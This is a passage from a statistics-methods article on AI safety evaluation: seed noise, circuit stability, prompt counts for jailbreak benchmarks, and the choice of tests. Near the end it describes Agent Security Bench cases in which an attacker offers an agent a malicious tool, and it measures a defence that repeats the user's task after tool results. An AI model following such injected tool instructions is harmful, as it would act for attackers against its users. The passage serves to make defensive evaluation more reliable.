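Seeds also affect the benchmark scores of sparse autoencoders, but measurements from fine-tuning bear most directly on safety training. The harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 that Fraser and colleagues found were the lowest and highest of five seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The models all received the same prompts, so the choice of prompts didn't contribute to this spread. Randomness in the answers to 440 prompts could account for a standard deviation of at most 2 points, which leaves more than 3 points for the seed. This was the most extreme case in the study, so typical seed noise was presumably smaller.

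The variation between seeds was still large enough to affect other conclusions. Fraser and colleagues also tested whether models become more harmful when they choose their words more randomly. For the models based on Llama, an open model from Meta, average harmfulness over five seeds rose every time. But the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model could have concluded the opposite.

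Akram and colleagues trained and tested one defence twice with identical settings. After an attack, one model refused 20% of harmful prompts and the other refused 40%. A simpler defence refused 30%, so which defence looked better depended on the run. The test used only ten prompts, so the two runs differed by just two answers, and random word choice alone could easily have produced that gap. The runs are good evidence that the test was too small, but a poor measure of seed noise. Akram and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their main result as an observed pattern, not an established effect.

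The clearest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, although it concerns mathematics and not safety. They compared two ways for a model to train on its own answers. One, called STaR, keeps the answers that match the known solution, and the other keeps the answers that agree with the majority. For each run, they divided the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve by the number it gained. STaR gave ratios of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45 over three seeds, so the model gained more than it lost in all three runs. Majority voting gave 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so the model lost more than it gained in two of the three. With only the first seed, majority voting would have looked less damaging than STaR.

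Across three seeds, accuracy with majority voting changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, a spread of nearly seven points. The models answered each of at least 175 problems 128 times, so randomness in the answers could shift these figures by only about one point either way. An error bar based only on the sampled answers would therefore have left out most of the uncertainty about the method.

Xu and colleagues found no clear difference between the methods on the first seed (p = 0.406). When they pooled the problems from the other two seeds, the p-value fell to 0.0076, but they did not rely on this result because three seeds are too few to justify pooling.

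Seed noise is sometimes small compared with the difference between methods, as in *DACE*. *HARC* (2026), which presents another safety-training method, found that its main conclusions held over three seeds. But it ran each baseline with only one seed, so the baselines' seed noise is unknown.

### Circuits that change with the data

Interpretability results can be unstable even when the model stays the same. A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. To find a circuit, researchers run the model on an ordinary input, replace the signal on one connection with the signal it would carry for an altered input, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for each connection over a dataset and keep the connections with the largest average effect.

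Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit found in this way is an estimate and, like any other estimate, needs a measure of uncertainty. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the standard deviation of a single connection's score across inputs was often about half the mean. Exact scores take a lot of computing, so researchers usually approximate them. With a common approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

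To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 *bootstrap resamples* of each dataset. Each resample is drawn at random from the original examples with repeats allowed, so some appear several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on each resample and compared the resulting circuits in pairs using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. It runs from 0 for circuits with no connections in common to 1 for identical circuits.

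The average overlap across three small models and three simple language tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each would have about that overlap if they shared 14. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and this average is well below 0.8.

Overlap was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets of the same kind (0.790) or reworded the prompts (0.799). This is a little odd, because bootstrap resampling is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size. They suggest that the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts better than individual connections survive sampling noise. They also did not reword the prompts for the verb task, so the averages cover slightly different tasks.

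The choice of search method could matter even more. On a task about comparing years, one variant of the search found a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. More data would not necessarily fix such a disagreement.

These results cover only one family of search methods. The Jaccard index also gives every connection equal weight, so a circuit could have a stable core while its less important connections vary. Since Méloux and colleagues used already trained models, their figures exclude any variation from retraining.

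### A pilot to find the largest source

A team can find out roughly which source dominates before paying for a full experiment. Fraser and colleagues tested one model five times and then trained five models, which is a good basis for a pilot:

1. Train one method with five seeds and test each model once on the same 200 prompts. Keep every answer and verdict.
2. Test one of those models four more times. The variance of its five scores measures the noise from answers and repeated judging.
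3. Subtract that from the variance of the five models' scores. The remainder estimates the seed noise.
4. Resample the prompts, keeping families together, and recalculate the average score each time. The variance of these averages mostly reflects the choice of prompts.
5. Score the stored answers with a second judge, and test the models on a second task. Two judges or two tasks are too few to estimate a variance, but a large shift is a warning.
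6. Divide each variance by the count planned for the full experiment, and spend the budget on the largest term.

If the five repeated tests have a standard deviation of 1 point and the five models have a standard deviation of 3 points, the seed variance is about 9 − 1 = 8, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If resampling the prompts gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points, more runs will help more than more prompts.

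With five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to almost 3 times the measured one, so the pilot can identify the largest source of noise only when it is much larger than the others. If resources allow, the team should repeat the first three steps for the other method, since seed dependence differed so much between STaR and majority voting.

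## How many prompts, seeds and tasks a comparison needs

A team can use a pilot to learn how noisy its scores are. To calculate how many prompts or training runs it needs, the team must also choose the smallest difference it wants to detect and how often it can accept missing a difference of that size. Researchers conventionally accept a 20% chance of missing it, which is called 80% power.

### Prompts when harm is rare

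Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate p₁ with the baseline and p₂ with the new method. If the two sets of answers are unrelated, the number of prompts needed for each method is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold. At 5%, it is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and 1.96 for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. The value of z₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80% power. The term in square brackets represents the noise in single answers. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a team needs about four times as many prompts to detect a difference half as large.

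If a defence cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per method to detect the difference. The noise term is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, which is 595 times the squared difference of 0.000025. Multiplying 595 by (1.645 + 0.84)², which is about 6.18, gives the number of prompts. Kaur reports the same figure, and 4,670 for a two-sided test.

Common benchmarks are much smaller. In Kaur's simulations, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts had 22.6% power to detect this improvement, and one with HarmBench's 400 had 18.7%. A team that had halved the harm rate would therefore fail to detect the improvement about four times in five. Power is low because there are so few harmful answers to compare. On 520 prompts, the baseline would give about five and the new defence two or three.

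Even a defence that never gave a harmful answer would be hard to distinguish from a baseline with a true harmful-answer rate of 1%. In a two-sided test, the baseline would need to give at least six harmful answers for the difference to be significant; five would just miss. With 520 prompts, it would give six or more only about 42% of the time.

Kaur assumed the 1% rate because developers publish few harm rates for leading models, and warned that the exact percentages depend on this assumption. The calculations also treat prompts as independent. If some prompts are rewordings of others, a team should multiply the required number of prompts by the design effect.

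The numbers fall quickly as harm becomes more common:

| Harm rate with baseline | Harm rate with new method | Prompts per method, one-sided | Prompts per method, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 37,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3,679 | 4,670 |
| 8% | 4% | 433 | 550 |
| 12% | 7% | 423 | 536 |
| 40% | 20% | 62 | 79 |

If an attack succeeds 40% of the time, 100 prompts are enough to detect a defence that halves that rate. Kaur examined eight test suites and found that four had adequate power to detect a drop in attack success from 8% to 4%.

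When harm is common, detecting a halving of its rate takes fewer prompts because the absolute difference is larger. For a fixed difference of 5 percentage points, however, the required number rises as the rates approach 50%. Telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 prompts per method in a two-sided test, nearly three times as many as telling 12% from 7%.

A benchmark's size is usually fixed, so it's often more useful to start from that size and calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the test would detect with 80% power. With 100 prompts and a baseline rate of 12%, the invented team could reliably detect a defence's effect only if it cut the rate to about 2% or lower.

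### More information from the same prompts

Pairing is the easiest improvement, since both models normally answer the same prompts. To distinguish attack success rates of 12% and 7% with a two-sided test, the team needs 536 prompts without pairing, but about 276 with pairing if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. It needs about 150 if every prompt that defeats the better defence also defeats the other one. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the same two assumptions reduce the one-sided figure from 3,679 to about 1,940 and 1,230 respectively. Even the smaller of these is more than twice the size of AdvBench.

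A team can also ask the model each question several times and average the scores. Miller gives a formula that covers both pairing and repeated answers:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A ÷ K_A + σ²_B ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the minimum detectable effect, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question from models A and B. Each σ² is the variance from randomness in one model's answers, which averaging several answers per question reduces. ω² is the variance across questions in the true gap between the models. Repeated answers don't reduce it, but it is smaller when the same questions are hard for both models.

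In Miller's first example, there is no answer noise and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. His other example has answer noise and only 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

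Further repeats would achieve little, because even with unlimited answers the minimum would be about 6.6 points. Fresh questions are also a better use of the same computing. A team with about 610 questions, each answered once, would do as well as one with 198 questions answered ten times, and would need less than a third of the answers. Repeated answers make most sense when good questions are scarce. (Miller's examples assume that questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, which is unlikely for a test on which models almost never fail.)

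Making the model always choose its most probable next word also leaves little answer noise, but Miller advises against doing it for that purpose. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples. The total noise is the same as with one random answer per question, but the team can no longer reduce it by asking each question again.

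### Choosing the most informative prompts

Many prompts in a safety benchmark are nearly useless for comparing models, because almost every model passes them or almost every model fails them. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, identifies the prompts that do distinguish between models. It gives each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For a model with safety level θ, the probability of a safe answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). An adaptive test updates its estimate of θ after each answer and picks the most informative prompt for that estimate.

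Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For HarmBench and two other benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Running so few items costs 97% to 99% less than running the whole benchmark. The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks as tests get longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

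In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest items that would rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. On most of the six benchmarks they studied, adaptive selection cut the number of items by 80% to 99.9%. On HarmBench, though, randomly chosen items worked just as well.

Like other approximate scores, though, these may be too rough to tell two similar defences apart. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a fixed 25-item test of refusal had a typical error of 0.047, about the gap between 12% and 7%. A 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of pairs of models on at least one benchmark, but more than half of the 41 pairs it couldn't separate were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer. Two defences applied to the same base model are probably more like those pairs than like two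 unrelated models.

A short test's score is also at least as uncertain as the full test's. If 400 prompts are too few to compare two methods, ten items that reproduce the 400-prompt score perfectly are too few as well. Spagliardi and colleagues add that an item's difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models used to estimate them, so a new kind of defence might fail on different prompts.

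### Training runs

A claim about methods requires enough training runs as well as enough prompts. The usual test for two averages is the *t-test*, which compares the gap between them with the spread within each group. The next table shows the gap that a two-sided t-test detects with 80% power. It gives the gap first in standard deviations between runs of the same method, then in percentage points, assuming that standard deviation is 3 percentage points.

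| Runs per method | Gap needed, in standard deviations | Gap needed if runs vary by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 9 points |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4 points |
| 20 | 0.9 | 3 points |

With three runs of each method, a team can reliably detect only a gap so large that the two methods' scores would hardly overlap. It would need about seven runs of each defence to confirm a 5-point gap like the invented team's.

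Simulations are consistent with these figures. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, drew artificial scores for two methods 10,000 times and counted how often each test detected the difference. The t-test detected a gap of two standard deviations 78.8% of the time with five runs per method. It detected a gap of one standard deviation 28.4% of the time with five runs, 56.0% with ten and 87.0% with twenty.

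A team that has done a pilot can use a simple formula from Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. It applies when the runs come in pairs that share a seed:

n ≈ 8 ÷ (Δ ÷ s)²

Here n is the number of pairs, Δ is the smallest improvement the team cares about, and s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. If Δ is 5 points and s is 4 points, the formula gives 5.1, so the team would plan six pairs. That is slightly too few. The formula treats s as known exactly, and a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in s, needs seven or eight. The difference matters less when n is large. (A caption in the same guide puts the requirement for an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations at nearly 80 seeds. The formula gives 200, which is about right.)

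The least reliable part of the calculation is the standard deviation estimated from the pilot. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) showed in *How Many Random Seeds?* that an estimate from five runs can easily be 40% too low. In their example, a team with an estimate that low would plan seven runs when it needed 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs in the experiment than the calculation suggests. Twenty pilot runs would take more compute than most safety teams' whole experiment, so a more realistic precaution is to plan with a standard deviation well above the measured one.

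Choosing the number of runs based on the gap seen in a pilot is also risky. Colas and colleagues did this in a worked example comparing two ways of training a simulated running robot. Five runs of each gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that five runs would miss a true gap as large as the observed one about half the time, and that ten would be enough. Ten runs of each did give a p-value of 0.0037, but the five-run pilot could have shown double the true gap or almost none of it. It is better to plan for the smallest gap that would change someone's choice of method, because that gap doesn't depend on luck.

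### Power by simulation

The t-test formulas don't apply to *rank tests*, which use only the order of the scores. With three runs per method, for example, the most common rank test can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Its power at the 5% level is therefore zero, whatever the gap. For rank tests, a short simulation is the easiest way to find the power:

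1. Choose a plausible distribution of scores for one method, based on the pilot or on earlier work.
2. Draw the planned number of scores for each method, and add the smallest difference that matters to one set.
3. Run the exact test planned for the real data, and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Repeat everything with no added difference. The share of significant results should now be about 5% or less.
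6. Increase the number of runs until the power reaches 80%.

The shape of the score distribution can change which test has more power. Colas and colleagues simulated comparisons with ten runs per method and a gap of one standard deviation. When scores followed a bell curve, the rank test had 50.6% power and the t-test had 56.0%. When scores had a long tail on one side, the rank test had 76.8% and the t-test had 65.7%.

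The fifth step is needed because some tests look powerful only by producing too many false positives. A bootstrap test seemed to have 91.4% power with five runs and a gap of two standard deviations, much higher than the t-test. But with so few runs, it also found differences between identical methods far more than 5% of the time.

### Tasks

For a claim about safety in general, the same formula works with tasks in place of pairs of runs. If one defence leads by an average of 5 points, and its lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gives 32 tasks. With ten tasks, a t-test would have 80% power only if the average lead were as large as its standard deviation across tasks, here 10 points.

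Few teams could find 32 suitable safety benchmarks, and the existing ones overlap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for 77% of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks. Models' estimated safety levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. A team that adds SORRY-Bench to HarmBench therefore probably gains much less than a full extra observation. These correlations describe differences between models, though, and a particular defence's gains could be less similar across benchmarks.

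One of the eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, measures willingness to answer harmless requests, and models that did well on the other two tended to do badly on it. A defence that simply makes a model refuse more could win on several harm benchmarks and lose on this one. Counting wins would make the defence look safer in general, even though the result depends mostly on which benchmarks the team chose. With only a handful of tasks, it is usually more honest to report the result for each one by name than to claim a general advantage.

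### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power matters even when a small test gives a significant result, because the estimated effect is probably too large. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), a guide to medical trials, warns that significant results from underpowered trials carry a high risk of exaggerating the effect or even getting its direction wrong. It calls these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors, following Gelman and Carlin (2014). Button and colleagues (2013) described the same exaggeration in neuroscience, where it is known as the winner's curse.

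The defence that lowers the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% shows how this happens. With 520 prompts per method, the standard error of the difference is about 0.53 percentage points, so a one-sided test needs an observed difference of at least 1.645 × 0.53, or about 0.88 points. An accurate estimate of 0.5 points would fail this test. Even when the team does nothing wrong, every significant result is therefore at least about 1.8 times the true difference, and the average significant result is about 2.4 times the true difference.

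With 80% power, significant results in a two-sided test overestimate the effect size by only about 12% on average. Significant results also rarely have the wrong sign unless power is extremely low. At 6% power, about one in five does.

Low power also raises the share of significant results that are false positives. Suppose one in five new defences halves a 1% harm rate and the rest do nothing. Testing 100 defences with a one-sided test at 80% power would give 16 true positives and 4 false ones. At AdvBench's 22.6% power, it would give between 4 and 5 true positives and still 4 false ones, so nearly half of the apparent successes would be false. The one-in-five figure is invented, but lower power raises the false share whatever the figure is.

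With five runs per group, a comparison can show a significant difference where none exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm, identical except for their seeds. Comparing two groups of five of these runs gave a p-value of 0.0016. Colas and colleagues (2018) also found that an algorithm differed "significantly" from itself with five runs on each side (p = 0.031).

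If journals and conferences favour significant results, the published effects of small studies will be too large on average. A team that uses a published effect to plan its own experiment will choose too few prompts or runs, and may fail to repeat a finding that is real but smaller than reported. This is another reason to plan for the smallest difference worth having. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference doesn't help, because it only restates the p-value.

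### Certifying one method

Checking whether one defence is good enough can take far fewer prompts than finding out which of two is better. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of seeing no harmful answers in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So if a test produces no harmful answers, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

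For 520 prompts without a harmful answer, Kaur gives an exact upper limit of 0.57%. In small tests, the rule gives a slightly higher limit than the exact calculation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a procedure for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms among 20 components, with an exact upper limit of 13.9%. The rule would give 15%. The paper counts this as a pass because it set a tolerance of 20% in advance, but it does not claim that the procedure never raises false alarms.

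By this standard, 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to put the harm rate below 1%, and AdvBench is big enough for that. It is far too small to compare a rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, which takes 3,679 prompts for each method. Two defences with perfect scores on AdvBench both have an upper limit of 0.57% on their harm rates, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

Certification tests can also lack power, so a model that meets the standard can fail. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of giving no harmful answers to 299 prompts. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a model's rate is below 1%, a developer would need roughly 2,000 prompts and a rule that allowed up to 12 harmful answers.

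A perfect score is weak evidence about rarer harms. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59.4% of the time. Getting that probability below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 300,000 for a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. The limit that a perfect score places on the harm rate also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' requests. Deliberate attackers, however, may write prompts more like the benchmarks.

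For rare harms, Kaur suggests using a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones, rather than running more prompts. If a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign by that team would be as strong evidence of safety as a clean run on roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 90% of acceptable models, a failed campaign would be no evidence of safety. These figures are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure its success rate on models known to be unsafe.

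The same reasoning applies when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a weapon. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), treat this as a one-sided test of whether the model's success rate is below a stated safety threshold. Applying the test to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of missing abilities had too little power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. They also propose checking the evidence as trials come in and stopping once it is strong enough, under rules set in advance. When the ability really is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. But a very small test is insufficient under any stopping rule, because a model that fails at a dangerous task 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of almost 14%.

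## Testing two methods on a few seeds or tasks

The choice of statistical test depends on what counts as one observation, whether the two methods' observations are naturally paired, and whether each result is a yes-or-no verdict or a graded score.

| One observation | Result | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Harmful or not | McNemar's exact test | Fisher's exact test |
| Prompt | Graded score | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Mann-Whitney test |
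| Run | Average score of the run | Sign-flip test or paired t-test | Permutation test, Mann-Whitney test or Welch's t-test |
| Task | Method's score on the task | Sign test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Rarely needed |

These tests all assume that the observations, or the pairs in a paired test, are independent, so a team making a claim about the methods should first average each run's scores over its prompts. The tests compare exactly two methods, and comparing three or more requires different tests.

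### Tests for paired results

The coin-tossing calculation for the invented team's 100 prompts was *McNemar's exact test*. Its p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split the prompts on which the models disagree at least as unevenly as observed, in either direction. For a split of five to zero, it is 0.0625. A common variant, the *mid-p* test, counts only half the probability of the observed split and so gives 0.031. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the mid-p test for 15 to 100 items because it performed best in simulations. The exact test guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, but the mid-p test can slightly exceed that rate. Since the choice can affect whether a result is significant, a team should choose the test before counting the results.

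If the two models answered different prompts, or the team has only the totals, it needs *Fisher's exact test*, the card-shuffling calculation that gave a p-value of 0.33 for 12 against 7.

Graded scores allow more choice. Suppose the team tests both defences on six tasks, and B leads by 6, 4, 9, −1, 3 and 7 points.

The *sign test* counts only how many tasks each method wins and drops ties. B won five tasks out of six, and six flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time.

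The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the order of the differences. The team ranks them by size, ignoring the signs, so the 1-point difference gets rank 1 and the 9-point difference gets rank 6. It then adds up the ranks of the tasks that A won, which gives 1. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Four of them are at least as one-sided as the observed pattern, so the p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625.

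The *sign-flip test*, a permutation test for pairs, works in the same way but uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. It also gives a p-value of 0.0625 in this example, but the two tests can disagree when one difference is much larger than the others. Both assume that the differences would be spread symmetrically around zero if neither method were better.

The *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its standard error, here 4.67 ÷ 1.43 = 3.26, which gives a p-value of 0.02. It assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and six tasks are too few to check that.

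So the same six results can give a p-value of 0.22, 0.06 or 0.02, depending on the test. None of these is a mistake, but a team that tries all four tests and reports the smallest p-value will get false positives more than 5% of the time.

### Tests for two separate groups of runs

Now suppose the team trains five models with each defence, all with different seeds. The harm rates are 9%, 12%, 13%, 14% and 15% with A, and 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 10% with B.

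For the *Mann-Whitney test*, the team compares every A run with every B run and counts how often B did better, which here is 24 of 25 comparisons. This share, 0.96, is also the estimated probability of superiority, from which Cliff's delta can be calculated. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, all equally likely if the defences were equivalent. Four of the 252 are at least as one-sided as the observed division, so the p-value is 0.016.

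The *permutation test* uses the same 252 divisions but calculates the difference between the group averages for each. The observed difference is 5.4 points, and again four divisions give a difference at least that large in either direction. With many runs, a computer can draw several thousand random divisions instead of listing them all, as long as it also counts the observed division.

Strictly, the null hypothesis of both tests is that the two methods produce the same distribution of scores. If the methods have the same average but one method's scores vary more, the tests can give significant results too often.

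### The smallest p-value a test can give

Tests that flip signs or reshuffle labels can produce only a limited number of p-values. With n pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value from flipping signs is 2 ÷ 2ⁿ. With two groups of n runs, the smallest from reshuffling labels is 2 divided by the number of ways to assign n runs to each method.

| Number of pairs, or runs per method | Sign, signed-rank and sign-flip tests | Mann-Whitney and permutation tests |
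|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.00016 |

With five pairs, a two-sided test based on the signs of the differences cannot reach p = 0.05. There are 32 possible patterns of pluses and minuses, each with probability 1/32 if the methods are equally good. The most extreme result is that B wins all five pairs, but a two-sided test also counts the pattern in which A wins all five, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. This holds whether B wins each pair by one point or by fifty. A one-sided test would give 0.031 if B won all five, but the team would have to choose that direction in advance and disregard any result in the other direction, however striking.

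The exact McNemar test has the same limit, where n is the number of prompts on which the two models' results differ. If the results of two very safe models differ on only five prompts out of 10,000, the test can't show a significant difference between them.

The second column shows a drawback of pairing. With five runs per method, a test on separate groups can reach a p-value of 0.0079, but a paired test cannot reach 0.05 because it allows only swaps within each pair. Pairing is therefore worthwhile only if the two runs in each pair have enough in common.

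### The case for the t-test

A t-test has no such limit. It compares the gap between two averages with a theoretical curve, so it can give a very small p-value even with three runs per method. *Welch's t-test*, the version for methods whose results may vary by different amounts, uses:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(s²_A ÷ n_A + s²_B ÷ n_B)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs.

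Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test for comparing training algorithms. They simulated scores for two equally good methods and checked how often each of six tests reported a difference. The t-tests' false positive rate stayed near the intended 5% when scores were bell-shaped, but rose to around 10% when at least one method's scores had a long tail on one side, regardless of the number of runs. Scores with two peaks also raised the rate when there were fewer than ten runs. Welch's rate was always slightly lower than the ordinary t-test's. Colas and colleagues suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 when the shape of the scores is uncertain, and they advise against using either t-test with fewer than five runs.

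They also had 192 real runs of each of two algorithms that train a simulated running robot. When they drew samples from these runs and removed the difference between the algorithms, the only test that gave slightly too many false positives was a rank-based version of the t-test. This is reassuring about the ordinary t-test, at least for scores of this kind.

Colas and colleagues' warnings against the other tests are less convincing. The Mann-Whitney test had very high false positive rates when one method's scores were symmetric and the other's had a long tail, and the rates rose with more runs. But they had given the two methods equal medians, and the test detects whether a run of one method is more likely than not to beat a run of the other, which can be true even when the medians are equal. Many of the false positives were therefore correct detections of a real difference, which would also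 explain why they became more frequent with more runs. The test does seem to have a real problem when both methods' scores have two peaks but one method's scores vary twice as much. In that case it gave more than 10% false positives at every sample size.

They also say that nobody should use the permutation test with fewer than ten runs per method. In their results, the test detected a gap of two standard deviations 59.3% of the time with three runs per method. An exact permutation test can't do that, because its p-value never falls below 0.10 with so few runs. Their version probably failed to count divisions of the runs that tied with the observed one, in which case the warning applies to that version and not to the exact test.

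With three runs per method, only a t-test can reach significance, and its result depends on the scores following a bell curve, which no one can verify from three runs. Showing all six scores and treating the comparison as provisional would be wise. With five or more runs per method, tests without the bell-curve assumption become practical. For a gap of two standard deviations, the Mann-Whitney test had 67.5% power with five runs per method, about 11 points less than the t-test. With ten runs, both had about 98% power.

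### Repeated runs against a single run

Many teams avoid the problem of few runs by running each method once and applying McNemar's test across the prompts. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools.

Bounite and Iklassov used Agent Security Bench, which contains 400 cases. In each case, an agent has a task to do and an attacker offers it a malicious tool. The order in which the agent sees its tools depends on an arbitrary number, Python's hash seed. Changing only this number changed 14.2% of the verdicts on average for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the attack success rate varied by only 5 percentage points across five seeds. Bounite and Iklassov replaced this order with a recorded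 random shuffle of the tools in each case, and ran the undefended agent with twelve different shuffles.

They then simulated defences with known effect sizes. They randomly divided the twelve runs into two groups of six and changed some successful attacks to failures in every run of one group. They repeated this 2,000 times for each effect size and counted how often each test gave a significant result. The randomization test below is the permutation test for separate groups, applied to each run's average attack success rate.

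| Planted drop in attack success | Randomization test, six runs per group | McNemar's test, one run per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 point | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |
| 5 points | 100% | 69.2% |

A 3-point drop means that about 12 more attacks fail. But a new shuffle alone changes about 54 verdicts between two single runs, some in each direction, which can easily hide a difference of 12. Averaging over several runs removes most of this noise. The attack success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, so the difference between two six-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, less than a quarter of the 3-point drop.

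The comparison isn't quite fair to McNemar's test, which had one sixth of the data. With four runs per group, the randomization test detected the 3-point effect only 65.0% of the time. All the groups came from the same twelve runs, and Bounite and Iklassov say the rates only illustrate power. The advantage of single runs also depends on the agent: McNemar's test detected a 3-point effect 53.5% of the time with an agent based on Mistral-Nemo-12B and 74.9% with one based on Qwen3.5-9B. The randomization test detected it every time with both.

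Single runs can also produce false positives. With the benchmark's original tool order, where one hash seed affects all 400 cases, McNemar's test was significant in 22.3% of the simulated comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B even though there was no effect. This figure is based on a handful of runs, some of which happened to differ significantly from each other. Across seven agents, three of the 52 pairs of undefended runs differed significantly, which is close to the 5% expected by chance. Some agents are therefore at risk of false positives, but the size of that risk is hard to estimate.

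More runs would have taken little computing time because the agents needed no training. A run of 400 cases took between 0.5 and 2.4 hours on a graphics processor. New test cases would also have helped because each case was shuffled separately, whereas the randomness in a training run affects every case.

### When the same seed makes a useful pair

Bounite and Iklassov also tested a real defence, the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. Two single-run comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, with different hash seeds, put the reduction in attack success at 4.5 points and 1.8 points. With six shuffles for the defended agent and six others for the undefended one, the estimate was 3.2 points. But the defended agent's shuffles were harder to defend against, as the undefended agent's attack success rate was 1.6 points higher on them than on its own six. When both agents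 were compared on the defended agent's shuffles, the reduction was 4.8 points.

They therefore gave both versions of the agent the same eight shuffles and applied the sign-flip test to the eight differences. Six pairs would have been too few, because the smallest p-value that six pairs can give, 0.031, would not have been significant after correcting for the six comparisons they were making. They then specified a final test in advance, using eight new shuffles. The defended agent did better on all eight, by 4.8 points on average, with a p-value of 0.016 after correction.

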